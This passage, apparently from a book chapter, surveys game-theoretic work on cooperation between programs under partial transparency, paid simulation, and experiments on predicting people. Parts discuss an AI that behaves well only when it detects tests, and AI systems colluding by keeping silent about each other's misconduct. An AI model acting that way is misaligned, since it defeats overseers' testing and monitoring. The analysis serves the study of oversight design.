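Most programs that deal with each other will never have access to each other's exact code. A seller may be able to send Tolliver test questions, or may know only which family of models it is built on. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a probability distribution over the programs the opponent could have submitted, such as 70% DupocBot and 30% unconditional defector.

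A transparency map determines these beliefs by assigning, to each program a player could submit, the belief that the opponent's program receives about it. If the belief is the same whatever the player submits, the opponent's program learns nothing and the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. If the belief always puts all its probability on the submitted program, the result is the same as if the opponent's program could read the code.

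The programs also need a rule for acting on a belief. Duclaux and colleagues start with an ordinary program, work out what it would do against each opponent that is possible under the belief, and add up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. The new program cooperates if the total is at least α, its caution level, so α = 1 requires certainty. Unlike the original DupocBot, a version that follows this rule can be exploited, because its proofs are correct for the programs they describe but the real opponent may be a different program.

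### Changes that the opponent cannot observe

Duclaux and colleagues say that Ada has an undetectable deviation if she can always replace her program with another that looks the same to Ben's program but acts differently. Formally, for every program Ada might submit, every belief it might receive and every action, there is a program that gives Ben's program the same belief about her as the original does, and takes that action when it receives that belief. They prove that if both players can do this, the outcomes of pure equilibria, in which neither player picks a program at random, are exactly the pure equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

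To see why, take any pure equilibrium between programs and suppose that Ada's action is not her best reply to Ben's. She could switch to a program that looks the same but takes a better action. Ben's program would receive the same belief and act as before, so Ada would gain, which can't happen in an equilibrium. The same argument applies to Ben, so their actions form an equilibrium of the ordinary game. Conversely, given any pure equilibrium of the ordinary game, the players can submit programs that take those actions whatever they observe. Neither player can then change the other's action by switching programs, and neither gains by changing only its own.

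One player with undetectable deviations is enough to prevent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If only Ada has them, then by the same argument her program defects in every pure equilibrium. Ben's program must then defect too, because otherwise he would do better by submitting a program that always defects. Making Ben more transparent doesn't change this. A perfect mimic of what Gauthier calls a constrained maximizer is an undetectable deviation.

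Black-box testing, in which the tester sees a program's answers but not its code, has the same weakness. Suppose a seller puts Tolliver through 500 practice negotiations and the program is honest in all of them. A version of Tolliver that is honest in those 500 but cheats in every other negotiation would produce the same record. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter bad behaviour only if the program can't tell real inputs from test inputs, and some language models do recognise tests.

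Where an agent can't tell the difference, testing can be powerful. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models an agent that is deployed only if it behaves well in simulation, and that doesn't remember earlier simulations. In a simple case, the agent gets 1 for behaving well after deployment, 10 for misbehaving then, and nothing if a test catches it. Since every occasion looks the same, it has to behave well with the same probability g each time. With n tests it expects

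gⁿ × (10 − 9g).

With one test, the agent's best choice is to behave well 56% of the time. This rises to 83% with three tests and 100% with nine or more. The agent still prefers to misbehave, but it can't do so after deployment without also risking misbehaviour in the tests.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also ran an experiment with the eight programs from their population simulations and the same payoffs. They built the beliefs from two measures of how similar two programs are. The behavioural measure counts how many of the eight opponents the two programs act differently against. The code measure counts the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger one. Under both measures, a belief assigns the highest probability to the real program and lower probabilities to programs that differ more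 from it.

For example, suppose each additional difference under the behavioural measure halves a program's probability. An observer facing a DupocBot then assigns a probability of 50% to DupocBot, 12.5% to each of three programs that behave differently from it against two opponents, and 12.5% to the other four combined. A DupocBot would cooperate with only three of the eight programs: its copy, an unconditional cooperator and TitForTatBot. Their probabilities add up to 64%. Two DupocBots therefore cooperate if α is 0.6 but defect if α is 0.7, even though each faces its own copy.

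To compare the two measures, Duclaux and colleagues define a transparency level t, the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the belief removes on average. Eight equally likely programs amount to three bits of uncertainty, so if H bits remain,

t = 1 − H/3.

At t = 0 the signal reveals nothing, and at t = 1 it identifies the opponent. They computed the equilibria and repeated the population simulations for each value of t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

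With α = 0.8 and behavioural signals, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection. At t = 0.48 there is a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. The uncertainty that remains at this point is about the same as in a choice between three equally likely programs. The lowest t that allows full cooperation at each caution level is:

| Caution level α | Behavioural signals | Code signals |
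|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate, and those that require certainty need full transparency. Less cautious programs start to cooperate at a lower t with code signals than with behavioural signals, but the reverse is true at α = 0.8 and 0.9.

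The jump is sudden because a program changes its action only when the probability it assigns to suitable opponents passes α, even though that probability changes gradually as t rises. All the programs in a run also share the same caution level, α. A population with varied caution levels might well change more gradually.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Below the thresholds, the simulated populations ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of t with behavioural signals, where they kept cycling and cooperated about 20% of the time.

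The exact thresholds shouldn't be applied to real AI systems. They come from a library of only eight programs and depend on the earlier simulations' assumption that the disputed proofs don't fit. If those proofs do fit, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but the more cautious programs also cooperate in some ranges of low transparency and stop as t rises, so there is no single threshold.

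The programs also accept their beliefs as given, without considering how they were made. The most likely program in each belief is always the real one, so a program that knew how the beliefs were made could identify its opponent at any t above 0. Neither player therefore has undetectable deviations in the experiment except at t = 0. At values of t above 0 but below the thresholds, cooperation fails because the programs are cautious, even though every change of program alters what the opponent observes. Undetectable deviations are therefore sufficient but not necessary for cooperation to fail.

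### Cooperating on a similarity score

Programs can sometimes cooperate with far less information than a belief about every possible opponent would give them. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies pairs of programs that see only one number, a noisy measure of how different they are from each other.

In the simplest example, a player who defects gets 1, while a player who cooperates gives the other player 3. Each player submits a threshold. The perceived difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, and a player's program cooperates if the difference it perceives is no higher than that player's threshold. If both players submit a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate.

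Suppose that one player lowers its threshold by a small amount δ. Its program now defects with probability 2δ, because its threshold has fallen by δ and the measured difference between the programs has risen by δ. The opponent's threshold hasn't changed, so the opponent's program defects with probability δ. The player gains 2δ from its own defections and loses 3δ from its opponent's, which leaves it worse off by δ. It loses because the score is accurate under deviation, so a player can't make its program more likely to defect without also making it look more different.

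Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that a single score, even one that is only ever 0 or 1, can support every outcome that full access to the code can, provided it is the right score. The score in their proof is 0 if both players submit exactly the intended programs and 1 otherwise. The programs themselves therefore need to know less, but whoever calculates the score has to know them very well.

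Learning systems don't easily find these equilibria by themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues had pairs of neural networks take turns learning the best response to each other in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma. Starting from random settings, the 26 pairs generally ended in mutual defection. The researchers also pretrained other networks to do well against copies of themselves and against random networks. Of 28 pairs of these networks, 26 settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

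Language models often cooperate when told that their opponent is similar enough to them, even without special training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma, from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in 7 of 10 trials, and not at all at higher scores. In their written reasoning, the models mostly considered their own payoff, and at high scores they increasingly treated the opponent's choice as tied to their own, much as EDT would.

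However, the source of the score had little effect on whether the models cooperated. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that it measured agreement on a particular test, such as a set of moral dilemmas or a personality questionnaire, and which test they named hardly mattered. When told that the score came from coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more at higher scores. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such a score, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. Unlike the thresholds in the earlier example, a random score doesn't change when the opponent decides to defect, so it gives a model no reason to cooperate. All nine models are smaller or older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may examine such claims more carefully.

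### Believing that a change of plan would show

Players may even cooperate without receiving any signal, if they believe that others would notice a change of plan. This idea comes from Halpern and Pass's *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), and *Translucent Players* uses it to explain why people cooperate in experiments. Halpern and Pass describe two firms that are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a firm a reward r, and being sued costs it p. Each firm estimates a probability ε that the other would detect its decision to sue and then sue too, so it doesn't sue if εp is greater than r. If the reward is $1 million and the penalty is $20 million, a firm won't sue if it thinks the chance of detection is more than 5%.

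Halpern and Pass put no limit on what players may believe about how others would react. An action is then irrational only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other action. With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, a player who cooperates might get 2 and a player who defects might get 0, so either choice can be rational. The theory explains how cooperation is possible but doesn't predict it. It also doesn't require the players' beliefs to be true. An AI system that wrongly thinks others can see its plans might cooperate, but only until it learns otherwise.

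### Paying to simulate an opponent

In the models so far, players get information about their opponent for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which a player can simulate the other for a fee. In its example, Alice can hand her savings of $100,000 to an AI system made by the company Bobble. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. If Alice cannot simulate the AI, she chooses to keep her savings.

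Now suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn exactly what it will do. She can't always simulate in equilibrium, because Bobble would then always make the AI cooperate and she could save the fee by trusting it blindly. Bobble would then be tempted to make it defect. The two temptations balance as follows:

- Simulating costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 whenever the AI would have defected, so she is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when the AI defects 7% of the time.
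- Cooperating earns Bobble $25,000, while defecting earns it $150,000 only if Alice trusts blindly, so Bobble is indifferent when she does this one time in six and simulates the other five.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, so both do better than if she had walked away. Cheaper simulation would make the AI defect less often without making Alice check it more often. If simulation cost only $1,000, she would still simulate five times in six, but the AI would defect just 1% of the time. In another equilibrium, Bobble's AI defects with high probability and Alice walks away without checking.

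Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation allows an equilibrium that is better for both players, if simulating takes little enough from the simulator's payoff. Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose two partners plan to start a business, and the first will later protect the profits with a password. If the second could learn the password by simulating the first, the first would refuse to start the business. The results assume that the simulated program is the one that will actually run, and that it can't detect whether it is being simulated.

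The results also assume that Alice learns the AI's exact choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the AI random numbers that Alice can't predict, so a simulation reveals only how likely it is to cooperate. If she trusts the AI, she gains $20,000 when it cooperates and loses $100,000 when it defects. She gains on average if it cooperates more than 83.3% of the time, so its owner has no reason to make it more reliable than that. Her expected gain is then zero, which doesn't cover the cost of simulating, so she walks away again.

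Alice can do better if she has a safer option, such as an arrangement with lower profits but less to steal. In the example, she prefers this option if the AI cooperates less than about 88% of the time. The AI's owner earns more when Alice trusts the AI fully, so the owner has a reason to keep its reliability at about 88%. At that level, full trust brings Alice nearly $6,000 on average. For AI systems, a faithful simulation may therefore not be enough to make an agent trustworthy, and the person relying on the agent may also need a way to respond to small lapses.

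### Cooperation as collusion

In all these models, cooperation is good for the players, but it may be bad for everyone else. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of firms that set prices with AI. Customers want the firms to compete, and cooperation between the firms' algorithms would be a form of price-fixing. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with cases where people rely on AI systems to check one another. Suppose each of two systems would gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both prefer neither reporting to both reporting. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent, so systems that cooperate are colluding against the people who oversee them.

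For these overseers, a level of transparency that lets two trading programs trust each other is a risk, because it could also let two misaligned systems rely on each other's silence. Undetectable deviations prevent useful cooperation between traders, but here they act as a safeguard, because a system can't count on a partner that could report it without warning. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest designing and monitoring what AI systems can learn about each other. Overseers can still study both systems closely while limiting what each system learns about the other.

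It may be hard to limit this knowledge in practice. Two copies of one model already have a lot of information about each other, and systems from different companies often behave alike. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and that someone could manipulate agents with made-up similarity scores. In their experiments, some models cooperated because of a score that contained no information about their opponent. This suggests that withholding accurate information would not stop such models from colluding if they assumed they were alike.

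## Experiments on judging a stranger's intentions

The models of partial knowledge assume a given accuracy for each player's information. Psychologists and economists have measured this accuracy in people by letting strangers talk, having them play a Prisoner's Dilemma once for money, and asking each player to predict the other's choice. The results mostly support Gauthier's view that people are translucent. But the accuracy they show is well below what his condition required in the worked example, where the chance of mutual recognition (p) had to be more than three times the chance of being exploited (q).

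### Thirty minutes of talk

The best-known experiment, described in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993), tests Frank's theory that trustworthy emotions are hard to fake. Students met in groups of three, got to know each other, then went to separate rooms, where each chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two. A player got $3 for defecting against a cooperator, $2 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. These are three times the payoffs in the worked example. The experimenters added a random amount to each player's total so that nobody could work out what the others had done.

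In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, published the same year, the three researchers report how well 99 of these students predicted each other after talking for 30 minutes. The students could promise to cooperate but knew that nobody could hold them to it. They made 198 predictions:

| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cooperation | 130 | 31 | 81% |
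| Predicted defection | 16 | 21 | 57% |

Only 26% of all choices were defections, so a prediction of defection was right more than twice as often as it would have been by chance. Overall, though, the students were right 76% of the time, only slightly more than the 74% they would have scored by predicting cooperation for everybody. They recognised 89% of the cooperators but only 40% of the defectors.

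The promises can't explain much of this. In several groups that the researchers taped, every player promised every partner to cooperate, so a listener had to go by something else. Promises did affect what people chose. When students could make them, 29% of economics majors and 26% of the others defected. When the experimenters banned promises, 72% and 47% did.

### Replications

Jeannette Brosig repeated the experiment in 2002, as did Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt in 2012, both times with pairs who talked for ten minutes. In *We can see inside* (2016), Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay reanalysed Brosig's data, ran three studies of their own and combined all six studies. They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge predicts cooperation when the partner cooperates, divided by the same odds when the partner defects. A ratio of 1 means that the judge can't tell cooperators from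 defectors.

| Study | Length of talk | Group size | Predictions | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan | 30 minutes | 3 | 198 | 5.5 (from the raw counts) |
| Brosig | 10 minutes | 2 | 394 | 2.6 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 25 minutes | 3 or 4 | 168 | 0.9 |
| Study 2 | 30 minutes | 3 | 167 | 2.2 |
| Study 3 | 10 to 20 minutes | 2 or 3 | 283 | 4.0 |
| All six, including Reed's | | | | 2.19 |

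The combined odds ratio is 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57), so people do better than chance, but the effect is small. At that ratio, judges who expect cooperation from 80% of cooperators also expect it from 65% of defectors.

The six results differ by more than sampling error would explain, and it isn't clear why. Sparks and colleagues point out that the study with no effect had the largest groups. Conversation length doesn't seem to explain the differences, since study 3 had shorter conversations than study 2 but a higher odds ratio. Prior acquaintance may help a little. Brosig's few acquainted pairs predicted each other perfectly, but leaving them out lowers the odds ratio only from 2.6 to 2.3. The analysis excludes players who openly said they would defect. Their partners always believed them.

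### Promises, faces and gestures

In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) tested how much accuracy depends on what people are allowed to say. They assigned students in Amsterdam to one of four conditions and asked each student for the probability, from 0 to 100, that their partner would cooperate. The last column below gives the average answer about partners who cooperated minus the average answer about partners who defected, so 100 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be no better than guessing.

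| Contact with the partner | Cooperation | Accuracy of expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten silent seconds, after choosing | 21% | 6 |
| Ten silent seconds, before choosing | 24% | 2 |
| Two minutes of talk, no promises | 43% | 16 |
| Two minutes of free talk | 77% | 37 |

The students gained no measurable information from looking at a silent partner. Talking without making promises may have helped, but the result is on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.07). In that condition, players could not say anything that their later choice might turn into a lie.

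Most of the accuracy came with promises. Of the 74 students who could talk freely, 61 promised to cooperate at least weakly, and 54 of those did. Of the 13 who made no promise, only three cooperated. A predictor that expected cooperation from everyone who promised and defection from everyone else would have been right about 64 of the 74, or 86%, without any model of how anyone decides. But this works only if people who mean to defect are reluctant to promise. Some in Amsterdam evidently were, whereas in the American groups on tape everyone promised.

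A promise may change what a person will do, or it may only show what sort of person is speaking. In an experiment discussed by He and colleagues, Ismayilov and Potters (2014) sometimes did not deliver people's written promises and told the writers so. People tended to keep the undelivered promises too, and they were about as trustworthy when they could exchange only irrelevant messages. This suggests that trustworthy people are more inclined to promise. However, He and colleagues think promises also have some effect of their own, because cooperation was much higher when they allowed people to make promises.

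The evidence on faces and gestures is thinner. Reed's team found that players who smiled while promising to cooperate were more likely to do so than players who showed contempt. DeSteno and colleagues (2012) found that people who often crossed their arms, leaned back, touched their hands and touched their faces were less generous to a stranger afterwards. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) found no relation between how often people made the same four gestures and whether they cooperated.

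Manson's team had 105 students make small talk in groups of three for ten minutes, and only then told them about the game. The students predicted 109 of 206 choices correctly, compared with 108 expected by chance. Predicting cooperation every time would have been correct 136 times. The students mostly assumed that others would act as they had. 87% of their predictions matched the choice they had just made towards the same person. In one analysis that controlled for this habit, students were more likely to expect cooperation from people with higher psychopathy scores. If that result holds up, it counts against Frank's theory, because it means that some of the people most willing to exploit others also make a good impression.

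Manson and colleagues argue that announcing the game beforehand turns the task from detecting defectors into detecting liars. That may be why their students did worse than Frank's. People who don't know that a game is coming have no reason to ask each other about it or lie about it.

### How far this is from Gauthier's threshold

Estimating p and q from the 1993 predictions requires strong assumptions. The first is that everyone who cooperated was a constrained maximizer and everyone who defected was a straightforward one. The others are that constrained maximizers judge people as accurately as the whole group did, that they cooperate exactly when they expect cooperation, and that two players' judgements of each other are independent. Under these assumptions, each of two cooperators recognises the other with probability 130/146, or 0.89, so p is 0.89², or 0.79. A cooperator mistakes a defector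 for a cooperator with probability 31/52, so q is 0.60.

The ratio p/q is therefore about 1.3. The worked example required a ratio of 3 in a population where half were constrained, and with 74% constrained it would still require about 2.4. Even if two cooperators always read each other correctly or incorrectly together, rather than independently, p rises to 0.89 and the ratio to 1.5, which is still too low.

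That study has the highest odds ratio in the table. For the combined result, let h be the share of cooperators that judges recognise, f the share of defectors that they mistake for cooperators, and ω the odds ratio. Then f = h/[h + ω(1 − h)], and with independent readings

p/q = h²/f = h[h + ω(1 − h)].

With an odds ratio of ω = 2.19, p/q is never more than 1.01, however trusting or suspicious the judges are. In any Prisoner's Dilemma, constraint can be beneficial only if p/q exceeds 1, so people with this accuracy would hardly ever benefit from it. For p/q to reach 3, the odds ratio would have to be about 11.

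The Amsterdam experiment shows what happened in each pair, so it allows a check that doesn't rely on independence. The game had the same relative payoffs (12, 8, 4 and 0). After free talk, both players cooperated in 25 of the 37 pairs, both defected in five, and seven pairs split. Cooperators therefore had a cooperating partner 88% of the time, and defectors had one 41% of the time. In Gauthier's model these two chances are rp and rq, where r is the share of constrained maximizers, so p/q is about 2.1. This is probably too high, because a constrained maximizer who spots a defector and defects in response counts here as a defector.

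Even so, the cooperators did almost as well as the defectors, averaging 7.0 against 7.3. Without promises, the ratio was 1.4, and cooperators averaged 4.1 against the defectors' 6.9. Free talk therefore brings people close to the point where constraint benefits them, at least in a population where three-quarters cooperate.

These comparisons leave out partner choice, which Frank's theory depends on. Players had to play with whomever they had met, but outside a laboratory people can refuse to deal with someone they distrust. People may also get better at judging others with practice, as Gauthier hoped. But mimics may get better at appearing trustworthy too, and *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* points out that such an arms race need not end with the two sides evenly matched.

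### Why people seem worse at detecting lies

Research on lie detection is less encouraging. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combines results from 206 documents and more than 24,000 judges who had no special equipment or training. On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Their 54% average is far below the 70% to 80% that Wapner gives for current methods of lie detection.

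Later work has mostly explained this figure rather than overturned it. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) concluded that judges do badly mainly because liars give few usable signs, not because judges look for the wrong ones. *The Use-the-Best Heuristic Facilitates Deception Detection* (Verschuere and colleagues, 2023) reported a more hopeful result. In nine studies, people who judged by intuition did no better than chance, but people told to consider only how detailed a statement was could tell lies from truths. This may not help a player much in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since "I will cooperate" is a statement about the future and contains hardly any detail.

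Part of the contrast with the Prisoner's Dilemma studies comes from how researchers report accuracy. Lie-detection experiments usually include as many lies as truths, while 74% of the choices in the 1993 study were cooperative. Averaging that study's 89% accuracy for cooperators and 40% for defectors gives 65%, which is the fair comparison with the 54% for lie detection. Judges in both kinds of experiment tend to assume that people are honest or cooperative, which raises their accuracy when most people are.

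Some real difference remains, and several features of the games could explain it. Players talk face to face and can question each other, whereas most judges of lies watch a recording. Players also have money at stake, and someone who plans to defect can reveal it by not promising to cooperate. Finally, many people cooperate if they expect their partner to, so a player who predicts cooperation and shows that trust may bring it about.

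The two kinds of study also differ in who decides to deceive. In most lie-detection experiments the researcher tells people whether to lie, often at random, so knowing what sort of person is speaking doesn't help. These experiments are therefore a fairly direct test of accuracy under deviation, much like rewriting half the copies of Tolliver. In the Prisoner's Dilemma studies, people choose for themselves. A judge who can tell kind people from ruthless ones will do well without noticing any deception, but will be wrong when a kind person decides to defect. We would expect the drop from 65% to 54% if people read character better than intentions, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

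None of the Prisoner's Dilemma designs shows that anyone modelled a partner's decision procedure. Players may have relied on demeanour, on the presence of a promise, or on how often people cooperate in such games, which they are good at estimating. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, raised the payoff from mutual cooperation in steps and found that cooperation rose from 23% to 60%, with players' expectations following closely. Bruttel and Petrishcheva (2024), in *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?*, found that communication makes players more optimistic about their partners, and where most partners cooperate, optimism alone makes more predictions correct.

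A sharper experiment would have two strangers talk and would secretly offer a random half of the players a bonus for defecting, some before the conversation and some after it. If players predicted defection more often from partners who were offered the bonus before talking, this would show that people can read an intention whatever the character behind it. The conversation could not reveal a bonus offered afterwards, so a player could foresee the defections it caused only by knowing how the partner responds to a new temptation. The existing studies collect choices within minutes of the conversation, which leaves players little time to change their minds.

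## Experiments on predicting people from their record and writings

A predictor can also forecast a person's choice without meeting them, from what they have said, written or done before. Language models have made this much easier, because a model can read a long interview or hundreds of survey answers and then predict how that person would answer new questions. The forecasts often look less impressive when compared with a much simpler method, such as predicting the most common answer for everybody. Only the improvement over such methods shows what the model has learned about the individual.

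### Simulating a thousand people from interviews

The best-known early result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played five economic games for money. They repeated both two weeks later. The researchers gave each interview transcript to OpenAI's GPT-4o and told it to answer as that person. GPT-4o matched 69% of the survey answers, while the participants matched 81% of their own earlier answers. Park and colleagues therefore described the simulations as 85% as accurate as the participants at reproducing their answers.

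In a revised version of the paper, they repeated the analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added more comparisons:

| Basis of the forecast | Survey answers correct |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other surveys | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model trained for this task | 75.2% |
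| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Giving everybody the most common answer is 75% as accurate as people are about themselves, so a figure of 85% is less impressive than it sounds. The interviews do add information about the individual, closing half of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency. Together with the other survey answers, they close two-thirds of it. Demographics add only about one point.

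Interviews improved the predictions of the newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, by about as much as they improved GPT-4o's. Under the same scoring, GPT-4o was right 65.6% of the time with an interview and 56.2% with demographics alone. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about four points higher in both conditions, so the interview still added about nine points.

Much of this gain requires no model of how a person decides. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten survey questions, and evidence for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Removing 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy by only about two points.

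The economic games, which included a Prisoner's Dilemma, are closer to Newcomb's problem, and the interviews didn't help predict people's choices in them. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave a mean error of 0.28. Simulations with interviews had the same error, and those with demographics alone had an error of 0.27. The participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21 on average, so people were consistent in ways that the simulations didn't capture. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people say they value without showing how they act on it when money or reputation is at stake.

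### Predicting the next choice from earlier ones

A record of actual choices might do better than an interview. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, describe Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama that they trained further on 10.7 million choices. The choices came from 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. The researchers held back a tenth of the participants and had Centaur predict each of their choices from the task and from what they had chosen earlier in it. Centaur gave the choice that the person actually made a probability of 64% on average. The original Llama gave it 56%, and psychologists' own models of the particular tasks gave it 57%. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published log scores of 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56.)

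Centaur mostly learned how people in general respond to a task. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data, then hid what each participant had seen and what feedback they had received, leaving only their earlier choices. The models lost 76% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. A person's record of choices therefore can't explain the accuracy by itself, although two earlier studies, with four experiments each, had suggested that it mostly could.

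Oh and Gobet also found that models about a hundredth of Centaur's size could match it at predicting new participants in familiar experiments. In unfamiliar experiments, larger models were clearly better. They conclude that such models estimate how predictable people are but explain nothing about how people choose.

Centaur's usual test is also easier than Newcomb's problem, because the model is given the person's earlier choices in the same task, while a predictor of someone's first and only Newcomb choice has none. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) finds Centaur much less reliable when it has to generate a participant's behaviour from scratch. In a card-sorting task outside its training, it kept following outdated rules far more than people do.

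Accuracy about people also does not carry over to other agents. In four economic games, Centaur predicted human choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%. Binz and colleagues count this as a success because human participants had shown the same weakness. It is a serious limitation for a predictor, since the artificial agent is the sort that departs from the usual pattern.

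*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a person's choices in one task help predict their choices in another. It followed 591 people, each of whom did several of twelve tasks. When the two tasks were of different kinds, its model gave the actual choice a probability 4% to 9% higher than Centaur did. For example, the probability rose from about 45% to 49% for choices involving risk or delay. Some of this improvement probably comes from training on these particular tasks, which Centaur had not been trained on. But the gain also depended on giving the model the right person's record, so some of it comes from information about the individual.

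### Digital twins

Several companies now sell "digital twins", language models that answer as a particular person after receiving a lot of data about them. In the largest public test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built each twin from one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the person and the twin the same new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the two answers, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the answer scale. They also measured how well the twins' answers correlated with people's answers to the same question.

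| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, answers from the language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving a model hundreds of a person's answers instead of only their demographics improved accuracy by 0.002, which is not statistically significant, but it did improve the correlation between predicted and actual answers. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example of two people who have similar demographics and rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographics might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but the twins put the two people in the right order.

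The order matters more for a choice between two options, because a predictor can correct a constant error by moving its cut-off. Suppose that half of a population one-boxes and that a predictor forecasts one-boxing half the time. The predictor would then be right 60% of the time if the correlation between forecast and choice were 0.20, and about 57% of the time if it were 0.15. With the standard prizes, either accuracy is enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing to someone who knows only the predictor's record. But the 500 answers would account for only about three percentage points of the predictor's accuracy.

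Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, but none did better overall than the older GPT-4.1. Their twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own.

Park and colleagues, in their revised paper, found the opposite when they gave their simulations both interviews and surveys. The simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The most likely reason for the difference is that the studies asked different kinds of questions. The General Social Survey covers much the same ground as a long interview about someone's life and opinions, whereas many of Peng's studies used new situations and materials. If so, a rich record helps most when the new question resembles the old ones, and Newcomb's problem is unlike almost anything most people have faced.

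Most real predictors would also have messier data. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that researchers had not yet published digital twins built from the mixed records that companies already hold, such as loyalty-card data. Ordinary writing may be a poor substitute for an interview. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and asked each model to answer a personality questionnaire as the posts' author. Answers based on the posts weren't consistently more accurate than the models' default answers or general population tendencies, and longer samples didn't reliably help. The models did worst on people with very high or very low scores, whom a group average describes least well. All four models are old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better with the same posts.

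### Adding a description of how the person decides

One experiment comes close to testing whether modelling how a person decides helps predict their answers. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a language model write three profiles of each of 100 people whose survey answers Peng's team had used. One profile covered the person's background and beliefs, another their values, and the third how they make decisions, including how long they think, how they handle uncertainty and which errors they tend to make. Two small models then predicted the person's answers to other questions from various combinations of the profiles.

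Adding the profile of values to the other two raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points with one model and 1.2 with the other. Adding the profile of decision-making to the other two changed accuracy by +0.6 and −0.2 points, neither statistically significant. The decision-making profile did give one small gain of 0.6 points on questions about cognitive biases, but only with one model and only when the profile of values was missing.

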